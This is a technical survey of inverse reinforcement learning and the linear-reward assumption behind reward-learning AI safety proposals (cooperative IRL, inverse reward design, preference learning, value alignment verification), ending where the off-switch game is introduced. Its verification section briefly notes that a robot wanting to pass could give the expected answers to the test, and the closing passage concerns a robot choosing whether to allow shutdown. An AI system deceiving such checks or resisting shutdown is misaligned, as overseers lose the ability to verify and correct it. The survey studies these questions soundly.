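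The model doesn't compensate for a missing feature. The sensible expert goes fast half the time, so if the delivery robot has only the features *fast* and *fragile*, the fitted weight on *fast* is zero. The robot then goes fast or slow with equal probability, whatever the cargo. That policy is worth −10, halfway between the sensible policy's 5 and the reversed policy's −25.

Other methods of the time used the same weighted sum. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) looks for weights that make the demonstrated path score better than every alternative by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. This works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrations clearly best, which is common with imperfect demonstrators. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior over rewards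 and updates it on each observed action. It treats an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of the best total reward that can follow it. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this compares actions at each junction instead of comparing whole paths. If three routes are equally good but two of them begin on the same road, the action model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the third 50%, while maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third.

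### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested these models on location data from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. Each route had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 trips from its start and destination.

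| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL performed best by a small but statistically significant margin. All three learned models use linear rewards, though, so the comparison tests the probability models and provides little evidence about linearity. The top row is more informative about linearity because a rule that assumes drivers care only about time already predicts 72% of the distance, and learning 22 weights adds about six points. The remaining fifth may come partly from things no feature recorded, such as a closed road or a passenger's request, and partly from habit or error, but the study can't separate these causes.

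### Letting features interact

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) took an early step away from a fixed list of features, with a version of maximum margin planning that adds new features to the sum as it learns. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) dropped the weighted sum of given features but kept the maximum entropy model of behaviour. It modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that tend to give similar inputs similar outputs. The algorithm learns a reward for each of a set of reference points, typically the feature values of states in the demonstrations, and interpolates elsewhere. It also learns how much each feature counts towards similarity, so irrelevant features stop affecting the reward.

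One of their tests has the same structure as the delivery robot. A person demonstrates driving on a simulated highway, going fast where possible but slowing down near police cars, so the value of speed changes sign near the police. In Levine and colleagues' maps of the learned rewards, their method penalises speeding near the police, while linear maximum entropy IRL doesn't capture this relationship. Their method learns how features combine, but the designer still has to supply the features, which here are the distances to each type of car.

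If the measure of similarity were fixed, the interpolated reward would still be a weighted sum of features, one for similarity to each reference point, and the likelihood would stay concave under deterministic dynamics. This no longer holds when the measure is learned. Levine and colleagues also had to add a prior to rule out degenerate solutions, in which reference points become redundant and the rewards shrink to zero.

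Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network for the reward. The gradient changes surprisingly little. For network parameters θ it is

∇L(θ) = Σ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) · ∂r(s)/∂θ,

summed over states. The bracket says how the reward in each state should change, and backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, turns that into changes in θ. If the reward is w·φ(s), the last factor is φ(s) and the formula reduces to the difference in feature totals. Linear maximum entropy IRL is thus the special case of a network with a single linear layer. For deterministic dynamics, the likelihood is still concave in the rewards themselves, but a network's rewards are not linear in its parameters, so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

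Their hardest test was a grid of red and blue cells, where the features of a cell were the colours in the three-by-three block around it. The reward was positive if exactly four of the nine were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. If both colours are equally common, the best weighted sum of the nine colours explains only about 5% of the variation in this reward. The network recovered the reward accurately, while the Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations because it assumes that similar blocks have similar rewards. On an easier grid, where the reward depended on distances to two kinds of object, the Gaussian process did well with fewer demonstrations, and the network matched it when given more.

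The researchers designed these rewards so that a weighted sum of the given features could not fit them. The tests therefore show what a network can represent, but not whether people's rewards have this form. A designer who knew the rule could also have made the reward linear by defining one feature that equals 1 for four blue cells and −1 for five.

### A robot that pours almonds

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, applied neural network rewards to a real robot arm. The main obstacle was Z, the sum over all paths, which nobody can compute for a robot whose dynamics are unknown. Their algorithm estimates Z from sample movements. It alternates between updating the cost function (a reward with the sign flipped) and improving the robot's policy under that cost, so the samples increasingly come from the movements that contribute most to Z.

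In one task, the robot had to carry a cup of almonds upright to another cup and pour them in. People guided the arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations. The cost function used the gripper's position and speed, along with features that a separate network had extracted from camera images. The robot succeeded in 84.7% of trials with a neural network cost function and in none with the simpler one that Finn and colleagues call affine.

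The simpler cost squared weighted sums of the inputs, so it is equivalent to a linear cost whose known features are the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products. Finn and colleagues say in a footnote that such a cost is linear in its coefficients. Its failure therefore shows that pairwise interactions between these inputs weren't enough. A person might still have found features that worked, although the cost the team wrote by hand for another task, placing a dish in a rack, made the robot so aggressive that it cracked a plate.

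The learned cost function for pouring didn't transfer well. The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it kept updating the cost function while practising with the cup in a new position, but only 34% of the time when it had to learn a policy for the new position from the finished cost function alone. The demonstrations cover a small part of what can vary, and a network can fit them using features that merely coincide with success. Finn and colleagues needed two extra penalties to limit this kind of overfitting, one of which assumes that a demonstration makes steady progress towards its goal. Unlike the earlier work, theirs includes no theorem on how many demonstrations are enough.

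### Apprenticeship learning as a special case

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy results from first inferring a cost and then optimising it. They let the cost c be any function of state and action and add a penalty ψ(c) that makes some costs less acceptable than others. The resulting policy π minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The function ψ*, which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of ψ, measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. The choice of penalty therefore determines which differences from the expert count.

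Suppose the penalty is zero for costs in some class C and infinite for all others. Then ψ* becomes

max over c in C of Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) c(s,a),

the most by which the learner's expected cost can exceed the expert's under any cost in the class. Minimising this is apprenticeship learning. If C contains the weighted sums w·φ with weights of length at most 1, the maximum is ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖, the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng's algorithms reduce. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, it is the learner's excess on its worst single feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game. If C contains every function, any difference in occupancy can be made arbitrarily costly, so the learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

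A class built on *fast* and *fragile* can't separate the delivery robot's sensible and reversed policies. But their occupancy measures don't overlap at all, so any method that matches occupancies can tell them apart.

Exact matching is impractical, because a learner with a finite sample of demonstrations would have to avoid every situation that the sample missed. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, uses a smoother measure of distance. It trains one neural network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's states and actions from the expert's, and trains the policy to produce states and actions that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with versions of the two linear methods on simulated control tasks, giving all three the same policy network and the same amount of practice.

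| Task (number of demonstrations) | Random policy | Abbeel and Ng's class | Syed and Schapire's class | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (1) | 19 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One-legged hopper (4) | 14 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Four-legged "ant" (25) | −70 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (240) | 123 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

Linear costs were good enough for the pole and nearly good enough for the hopper. On the humanoid they got about half the expert's score, and on the ant they did far worse than acting at random. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to cost classes that contain no cost explaining the expert's behavior, which they consider common unless someone designs the features very carefully. The margins were measured against particular features, so better features might narrow them. An earlier paper by Ho, Jayesh Gupta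 and Ermon, *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016), had identified larger cost classes as the way to achieve exact imitation.

GAIL learns a policy without recovering a reward function. When training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert and outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The learned policy is for the original environment, and there is no reward with which to train another policy in a new one.

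### What behaviour can't reveal about the reward

Recovering a reward that works elsewhere runs into a limit that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ of the state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run, the additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀),

as long as Φ is bounded. Everything cancels except a term for the starting state, which the policy can't affect. This change, called reward shaping, therefore leaves the ranking of policies as it was. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the corresponding theorem for maximum entropy models, which economists had established in 2002 for models of repeated choice. With known dynamics and discounting, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by the expected value of a shaping term. Unlimited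 data from a single expert doesn't narrow this down.

A short list of known features often does, because most shaping terms aren't weighted sums of the listed features. Someone who moves to a neural network loses this restriction along with the others. (If the list is wrong, of course, the restriction picks out a wrong reward.)

Shaping matters when the dynamics change. Suppose an agent in a maze has to walk around the left side of a wall, and the learned reward adds a shaping bonus for each step of that route. If someone moves the wall so that only the right side is open, a reward that gives the bonus for the old actions still favours going left.

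Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two parts. They kept GAIL's contest between policy and discriminator, but built the discriminator around a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g and h are neural networks. The hope is that h absorbs the shaping and leaves the true reward in g. They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected.

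Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130, well below the 315 from training on the true reward. GAIL's old policy scored −59 and failed to move forwards. In the original environments, where nothing had to transfer, their method and GAIL did about equally well. They didn't compare the learned reward with a linear one.

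Kang argues that dropping any of the theorem's conditions, including that training reaches an exact equilibrium, brings the ambiguity back. The state-only condition excludes the delivery robot, whose reward depends on the speed it chooses. Economists instead resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, such as replacing the engine in John Rust's classic study of bus maintenance. The choice probabilities and the dynamics then determine all the other rewards without any assumption of linearity, but someone has to know the reward of that one action.

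### Guarantees for linear rewards in 2026

Linear rewards are still standard in teaching and theory. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents maximum entropy IRL with feature expectations and a weight vector. The strongest recent statistical results also assume a weighted sum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a close relative of Ziebart's method that minimises

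J*(w) − w·f̃,

where J*(w) is the best value that any policy can achieve with weights w, including a bonus for entropy. This loss is convex (the mirror image of concave) even when the dynamics are random, whereas the likelihood in general loses its good shape in that case.

They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the learner's distribution over whole runs equals the expert's and grows as the two diverge. With n demonstrations, the part of this error that comes from limited data shrinks like 1/n, while earlier bounds on comparable errors shrank like 1/√n. Cutting that part to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations, compared with a hundred times as many under the earlier bounds.

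The proof relies on linearity. Demonstrations enter the loss only through f̃, the average feature totals, so sampling error adds a linear term to the loss without changing its curvature. A bound on the error in f̃ then gives a bound on the error in the weights w. With a neural network reward, sampling error can distort the loss differently at every setting of the parameters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave more general reward classes to future work. Their features may come from a pretrained network, but in the theorem they stay fixed while the learner fits the weights.

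The guarantee also covers experts whose behaviour no reward in the class can explain. Then the learner approaches the best policy the class allows, but the gap between that policy and the expert's remains however many demonstrations the learner sees. For the delivery robot whose only features are *fast* and *fragile*, the best policy is the coin flip. Over ten deliveries, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all of the sensible expert's choices.

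## AI safety proposals built on linear rewards, 2016 to 2021

Some of the people who brought reward learning into AI safety had helped to invent it. Stuart Russell co-developed the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote the 2004 guarantee on matching feature expectations. They worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan at Berkeley on two proposals for machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Dragan also co-wrote two other papers, one on learning from comparisons and one on testing whether a robot's values match a person's. All four papers use rewards of the form w·φ, a weighted sum of features. Some use this form only to make a calculation tractable, but the main theorem of the paper on testing values depends on it.

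### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from two problems with using ordinary IRL to align a robot with a person. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of a person who wants coffee every morning will want coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to slow down, explain the steps and point out the spare beans.

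Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over a set Θ of possible values. Both players receive the same reward, so the robot does well only by serving the human, and the human has a reason to help the robot learn.

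This definition doesn't require the reward to be linear. The parameter θ could be the weights of a neural network or a number that selects one of several arbitrary reward tables. The main structural theorem doesn't require linearity either. It reduces the search for the best pair of policies to a planning problem for a single agent that can't observe everything, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. As a result, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, rather than the whole history.

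The single planner must still choose a human action for each possible θ at every step. With five actions and ten values of θ, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways to do that. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational.

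The game does assume realizability, since the human's actual θ has to be in Θ. If Θ contains only weightings of *fast* and *fragile*, the delivery robot can't learn what its owner wants, however cooperative the owner is. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), brings this line of work together and analyses a related game in which a person gives a robot orders. If the robot's model leaves out properties the person cares about, the robot goes on taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

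### Where feature totals enter the game

Linear rewards appear in the apprenticeship version of the game, where the human first demonstrates and the robot then acts unsupervised on what it has learned. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the human can make two items in total, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

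Suppose that θ is 0.49 and the robot's prior is uniform. A human who maximises only the immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore loses 0.02 of immediate reward but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

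Making one paperclip and one staple, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51, while making two staples followed by 90 staples is worth 92(1 − θ). The first is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human should switch to making two paperclips when θ is above 51/92. So acting as an expert is not always the best way to teach. The example uses a linear reward, but one example is enough to prove that such games exist, so the conclusion doesn't depend on rewards being linear in general.

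The theorem about the robot's behaviour once it is alone is more delicate. As formally stated, it tells the robot to maximise reward for the mean θ in its belief. The explanation before it refers to the mean reward function instead, and the two are the same if the reward is linear in θ (a constant term does no harm):

E[ R(s,a;θ) ] = R(s,a; E[θ]).

Suppose a robot is hanging a picture, and the owner wants it at a height θ of either 1 metre or 2 metres, with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the picture ends up within 10 centimetres of the right height and 0 otherwise. A robot that uses the mean θ, 1.5 metres, is certain to be wrong, while one that maximises the mean reward picks 1 metre or 2 metres and is right half the time. So the rule about the mean θ, unlike the rule about the mean reward, does not hold for every reward function.

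For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restrict the reward to φ(s)·θ, explicitly in order to get an efficient algorithm. Abbeel and Ng's result then applies, and the robot's best response to an expert is to match the feature totals that it saw. A human who knows this can choose a demonstration τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward the human receives while demonstrating. In the second, φ_θ contains the feature totals the robot would expect from someone with that θ, so the term penalizes the human for giving a misleading impression of θ. The weight η sets the trade-off between the two terms.

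They tested this rule on a grid where each feature was highest at a known point and faded with distance. An algorithm played the human, and the robot learned by maximum entropy IRL. The expert demonstration went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, which taught the robot little except where the maximum was. The instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random settings of θ, with either 3 or 10 features, instructive demonstrations left the robot with less regret, which is the gap between the reward it got and the reward it could have got if it had known θ. This supports the claim about teaching, but it doesn't test the linear assumption, because the true rewards were weighted sums of features the robot already had.

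Without linear rewards, the matching rule no longer applies, but the game, the reduction to one planner, and the human's reason to teach all remain. The off-switch game, from the same group, models a robot deciding whether to let a person turn it off, and it doesn't need features.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function instead of demonstrating the behavior they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She writes a reward function that works well on dirt paths and lawns, but she never thinks about lava. If the robot later encounters lava, her function will assign the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

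They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given the world she wrote it for. Call her written weights w̃ (the proxy), her true weights w*, and the training world M̃. A whole trajectory ξ earns w·φ(ξ). The assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it produces behaviour in the training world that is good by her true standards:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β·E[ w*·φ(ξ) ] ).

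The average is over the trajectories of a robot that follows the proxy in the training world, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing proxies.

This is where the derivation uses linearity. The average reduces to w*·φ̃, where φ̃ holds the proxy-following robot's feature expectations. The computer has to plan only once for each proxy. After that, a single multiplication gives the proxy's value under any candidate for the true weights. Bayes' rule then gives

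P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w)·exp( β w·φ̃ ) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies that Alice could have written.

Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. One shortcut is to use a random sample of proxies. The other is to use the normalising constant from maximum entropy IRL. This amounts to having the robot work out how it would behave under the proxy in the training world, treat that behaviour as β demonstrations from Alice, and run IRL on them.

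The formula explains why the robot remains unsure about lava. Suppose lava has its own feature. No training trajectory crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy. Two candidate rewards that differ only in their weight on lava therefore have the same exponential and the same Z(w). The robot's belief about that weight stays at the prior, whatever weight Alice gave lava in her proxy.

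Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If it maximises its expected reward, linearity means that it acts on the mean weights, as in the cooperative game, and its uncertainty has no effect on its choice. Suppose each step adds −0.1 to the reward, the direct route takes five steps including one across lava, and a detour takes nine. The robot assigns equal probability to lava adding −5, 0 or 5. The expected reward is −0.5 for the direct route and −0.9 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot assume the worst among weights sampled from its belief. The direct route's reward is then −5.5, and the robot takes the detour.

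They considered two versions of this rule, one that finds the worst weights for the whole trajectory and one that finds them separately at each step. The second was substantially more robust in their tests, probably because the sample then needs to contain only a pessimistic weight vector for each terrain, rather than a single vector that is pessimistic about every terrain.

Planning for the worst case among candidate rewards requires a reference point that scores zero. If the candidates disagree about which of two actions is better and the designer encodes the second action's features as zeros, that action scores 0 under every candidate. The first scores below 0 under at least one, so the robot always picks the second. Encoding the first action's features as zeros instead reverses the choice. Of the reference points tested in "Inverse Reward Design", the average feature totals from training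 worked best, which the paper attributes to the similarity between the training and test worlds.

### Lavaland

The experiments took place on a grid called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The failure rate was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the two easier versions, the robot had indicator features for terrain. One version included a feature for lava, which Alice had never considered. In the other, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for those cells, while one that uses inverse reward design infers that weights on either sensor would explain the proxy equally well, so it goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

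Real designers rarely have a feature for the thing they forgot, so the harder versions replaced the indicators with 50 random numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution whose means and variances depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to assign rewards of 1 to targets, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In the "raw observations" version, she used 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains to fit a linear regression from the 50 numbers to these rewards. In the "classifier features" version, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to those labels.

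With raw observations, inverse reward design avoided lava essentially as well as it had in the easier versions, although no feature represented lava. With classifier features, the task was much harder for all the methods. The literal robot did badly because a map has many lava cells and the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as a target. Inverse reward design had trouble because a classifier is a nonlinear function of the observations. It had to find rewards linear in the 50 observed numbers that reproduced behaviour based on the classifier's labels, while also estimating its uncertainty. With raw observations, the proxy was already linear in those numbers. Breaking linearity therefore explains part of the difference between the two versions, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how much, because misclassification also hurt the literal robot.

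The linear assumption is also easy to satisfy with fifty numbers. There are only four terrains, and whatever rewards are chosen for four typical points in a 50-dimensional space, some weighted sum produces them. A reward that matches Alice's on dirt, grass and targets but penalises lava is therefore almost certainly among the candidates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the use of linear rewards a "key limitation". Their example is a version of Lavaland that encodes terrain as red, green and blue values, where probably no candidate would represent the true reward well. The colours in their own pictures show how badly this can go. Targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. In pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so any weighted sum of the three values satisfies

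reward(target) = reward(lava) + reward(grass).

If targets are worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth 1.2. Every weighted sum that gives grass a negative reward gives lava a higher reward than the target. Assuming the worst doesn't protect the robot here, because all the candidates overrate lava.

Even when the method works, the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. The paper suggests that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

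### Linear questions about a nonlinear reward

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) took up that suggestion. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets about overnight flights because her program never wrongly picks one in training. Under the paper's method, Alice picks the best reward function from a small set instead of supplying a single final one. One function might lead to a $6 overnight flight and another to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

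They kept the proxies linear and dropped the restriction on the true reward r*. The model of Alice becomes

P(w̃ | r*) ∝ exp( β·E[ r*(ξ) ] ),

and r* can be any function over which the robot can do Bayesian inference. Without linearity, one vector φ̃ no longer summarises a proxy's behaviour. The program stores a sample of trajectories for each proxy and scores them under each candidate reward. That costs more computation, but the idea of treating a written reward as evidence survives intact.

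In one experiment, the true reward was a quadratic function of 20 features, with hundreds of interaction terms, while the questions included only linear rewards. The method still learned the true reward well, because a simulated Alice judged these linear proxies by the behaviour they led to. A version that wrongly assumed the true reward was linear became nearly certain of its answer and then did badly in new environments. This overconfidence is dangerous because the method relies on its uncertainty to act cautiously.

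Mindermann and colleagues still rely on a fixed list of features, though a longer one that includes products of features. They plan with the average of the candidate rewards, which they can compute because every candidate is a weighted sum of the items on that list. They acknowledge that their questions can't reveal the weight on a feature that never occurs in training, such as lava.

### Comparisons as cuts through the space of weights

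People can often say which of two robot movements they prefer when they couldn't demonstrate either. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, designed a method that chooses which comparisons to show. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the mathematics. If the reward is w·φ(ξ), preferring trajectory A to trajectory B means

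w·( φ(A) − φ(B) ) > 0.

If ψ is the difference in features, the weights w that satisfy w·ψ > 0 lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so each answer eliminates the weights on one side. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any preferences, so the learner can limit w to length 1. With two features, w can then be described by a single angle, and a well-chosen question halves the range of possible angles. Ten reliable answers to such questions narrow the range from 360 degrees to about a third of a degree.

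People make mistakes, so the method only lowers the probability of weights on the wrong side of the plane. Under the usual model, someone with weights w prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

As in maximum entropy IRL, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights w. If the prior is also log-concave, the distribution over weights keeps a single peak after any number of answers, which makes it easy to sample from.

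The learner then picks the comparison that removes the most probability whichever answer it gets. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally hard, but choosing them greedily still has a performance guarantee. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that the problem is submodular, which roughly means that a question removes less the more questions have come before it. In Bıyık and Sadigh's version of the guarantee, which applies to asking one question at a time, the greedy method removes at least 95% as much probability as the best strategy if it asks about three times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling and from the search for trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues found that, in a driving simulator, their algorithm reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

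A question can get the highest guaranteed score for volume removal and still teach the learner nothing. Comparing a trajectory with itself gives ψ = 0, so under the probability model above, both answers have probability ½ whatever the weights are, and either answer removes half the volume. *APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, describes how, in practice, volume removal often shows people two very similar trajectories. Later methods choose questions by how much information the answer should give about w, or by the regret that a mistake would cause.

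None of these selection rules helps the delivery robot if its features are *fast* and *fragile*. Comparing fast with slow gives the same ψ for both kinds of cargo, because the fragility cancels out. The learner therefore treats the two contradictory answers as answers to the same question and models the contradiction as human error. If both kinds of cargo come up equally often, it assigns more and more probability to speed not mattering.

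In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also ask people which feature was most responsible for their preference. Their driving reward had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In simulations, the extra question led to more accurate weights for the same number of queries. It also seemed to help people choose the better trajectory. Estimates from a small pilot imply that, when two trajectories differed in reward by 0.5, people picked the better one about 94% of the time with the extra question and 69% without it. This may be partly because the method chose pairs that differed in only a few features.

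But the answer has to be a feature from the robot's list. Someone who disliked a trajectory for a reason not on the list could say "I don't know", but the model would treat this as evidence that the listed features mattered about equally.

More flexible reward functions can also be learned from comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. Each answer then indicates which of two function values is higher, instead of cutting a space of weights with a plane. They describe their motivation as a dilemma between rewards that are linear in predefined features and less structured rewards that need enormous amounts of data. Later papers still use the linear form. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) assumes a linear combination of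 given features, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on underspecified rewards, uses comparisons to infer weights on features.

### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short set of questions that could check whether any trained robot's values match a person's before it is deployed. They call a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function from every state.

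Their main theorem assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward of its own, and that this reward is w'·φ with the same features φ as the human's reward w·φ. Let Φ(s,a) be the discounted feature totals that follow from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally by the human's standards. The robot passes if

w'·( Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b) ) > 0

for every state s, every action a that the human considers optimal there, and every action b that the human doesn't.

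Passing is enough to guarantee that the robot never takes an action the human considers suboptimal. The inequalities imply that no single departure from the human's best policy would score higher under the robot's weights, so that policy is also optimal for the robot. Because the inequalities are strict, any action the human considers suboptimal is strictly worse for the robot too. If the test used ≥ instead of >, the zero reward would also pass.

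The list of inequalities can be long, but many are redundant. Brown and colleagues give the example of an island grid where reaching the green goal has a reward of 50, each white cell has a reward of −1, and each water cell has a reward of −50. Two questions are enough to verify any robot covered by the theorem: whether it prefers going to the goal over crossing more white cells, and whether it prefers crossing white cells over crossing water.

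Such a test is finite because the features are known. With k features, the robot's reward in every state depends on the k weights in w'. The tester can ask for the robot's reward in at most k well-chosen states, solve the resulting linear equations for w', and check the inequalities without watching the robot act. If every state has its own feature, the tester may have to ask about every state. A robot that also values an unlisted feature can wrongly pass the test, because if that feature is absent from the states the tester asks about, the equations still give the expected weights.

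The theorem also assumes the robot answers truthfully, so a robot that knew the right answers and wanted to pass could give them. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester assumes nothing about the robot. For example, a robot that chooses at random between a good action and a bad one still has about a one in a million chance of choosing well 20 times in a row.

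They tried the approach in Sadigh and colleagues' driving simulator, using comparisons between trajectories. With a simulated human, one test classified every robot correctly with six questions chosen from 100 earlier comparisons. These robots were other sets of reward weights, so the shared-feature assumption held. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. The lower accuracy could come from human error, features that people care about but the simulator lacks, or both.

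Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their "biggest assumption". They reply first that the features can be arbitrarily complex, including the output of a neural network; second, that a robot can sometimes notice that its features don't explain what a person is telling it, and ask for new ones; and third, that an approximate feature list may still give a useful test. The formula does allow features learned by a network, but that doesn't show that a person and a robot would share them. The pilot is some evidence for the third reply, since people answered by looking at images, though 72% is far below the certainty that the theorem guarantees.

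The same paper also shows that, for rewards "not necessarily linear in known features", two queries can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. The argument uses the familiar bound of 2e/(1−γ), here on what an agent loses by optimising a reward function that is wrong by at most e in every state.

However, each of the two queries requires the robot's complete policy in a test environment. On a grid with 16,384 cells, that means 16,384 actions per query, whereas the first theorem requires at most ten numbers when there are ten known features. The tester must also be able to build environments with whatever dynamics the test requires.

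| Proposal | Where it uses linearity | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative IRL | The robot acts on the mean θ, and demonstrations teach through feature totals | The game, the reduction to one planner and the human's reason to teach |
| Inverse reward design | One vector of feature expectations gives a proxy's value under every candidate reward | The written reward as evidence, with more computation and candidates that come close to the true reward |
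| Active preference learning | Each answer cuts the space of weights with a plane, and the distribution over weights keeps a single peak | Well-chosen comparisons with a more flexible reward, which may need more data |
| Value alignment verification | A few weights determine the robot's reward in every state | A two-query test that needs complete policies in specially built environments |

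## Safety theorems that do not need linear features, 2016 to 2026

Many well-known theorems in AI safety hold for any reward function, but they rely on strong assumptions about people and environments.

### A robot that lets a person switch it off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

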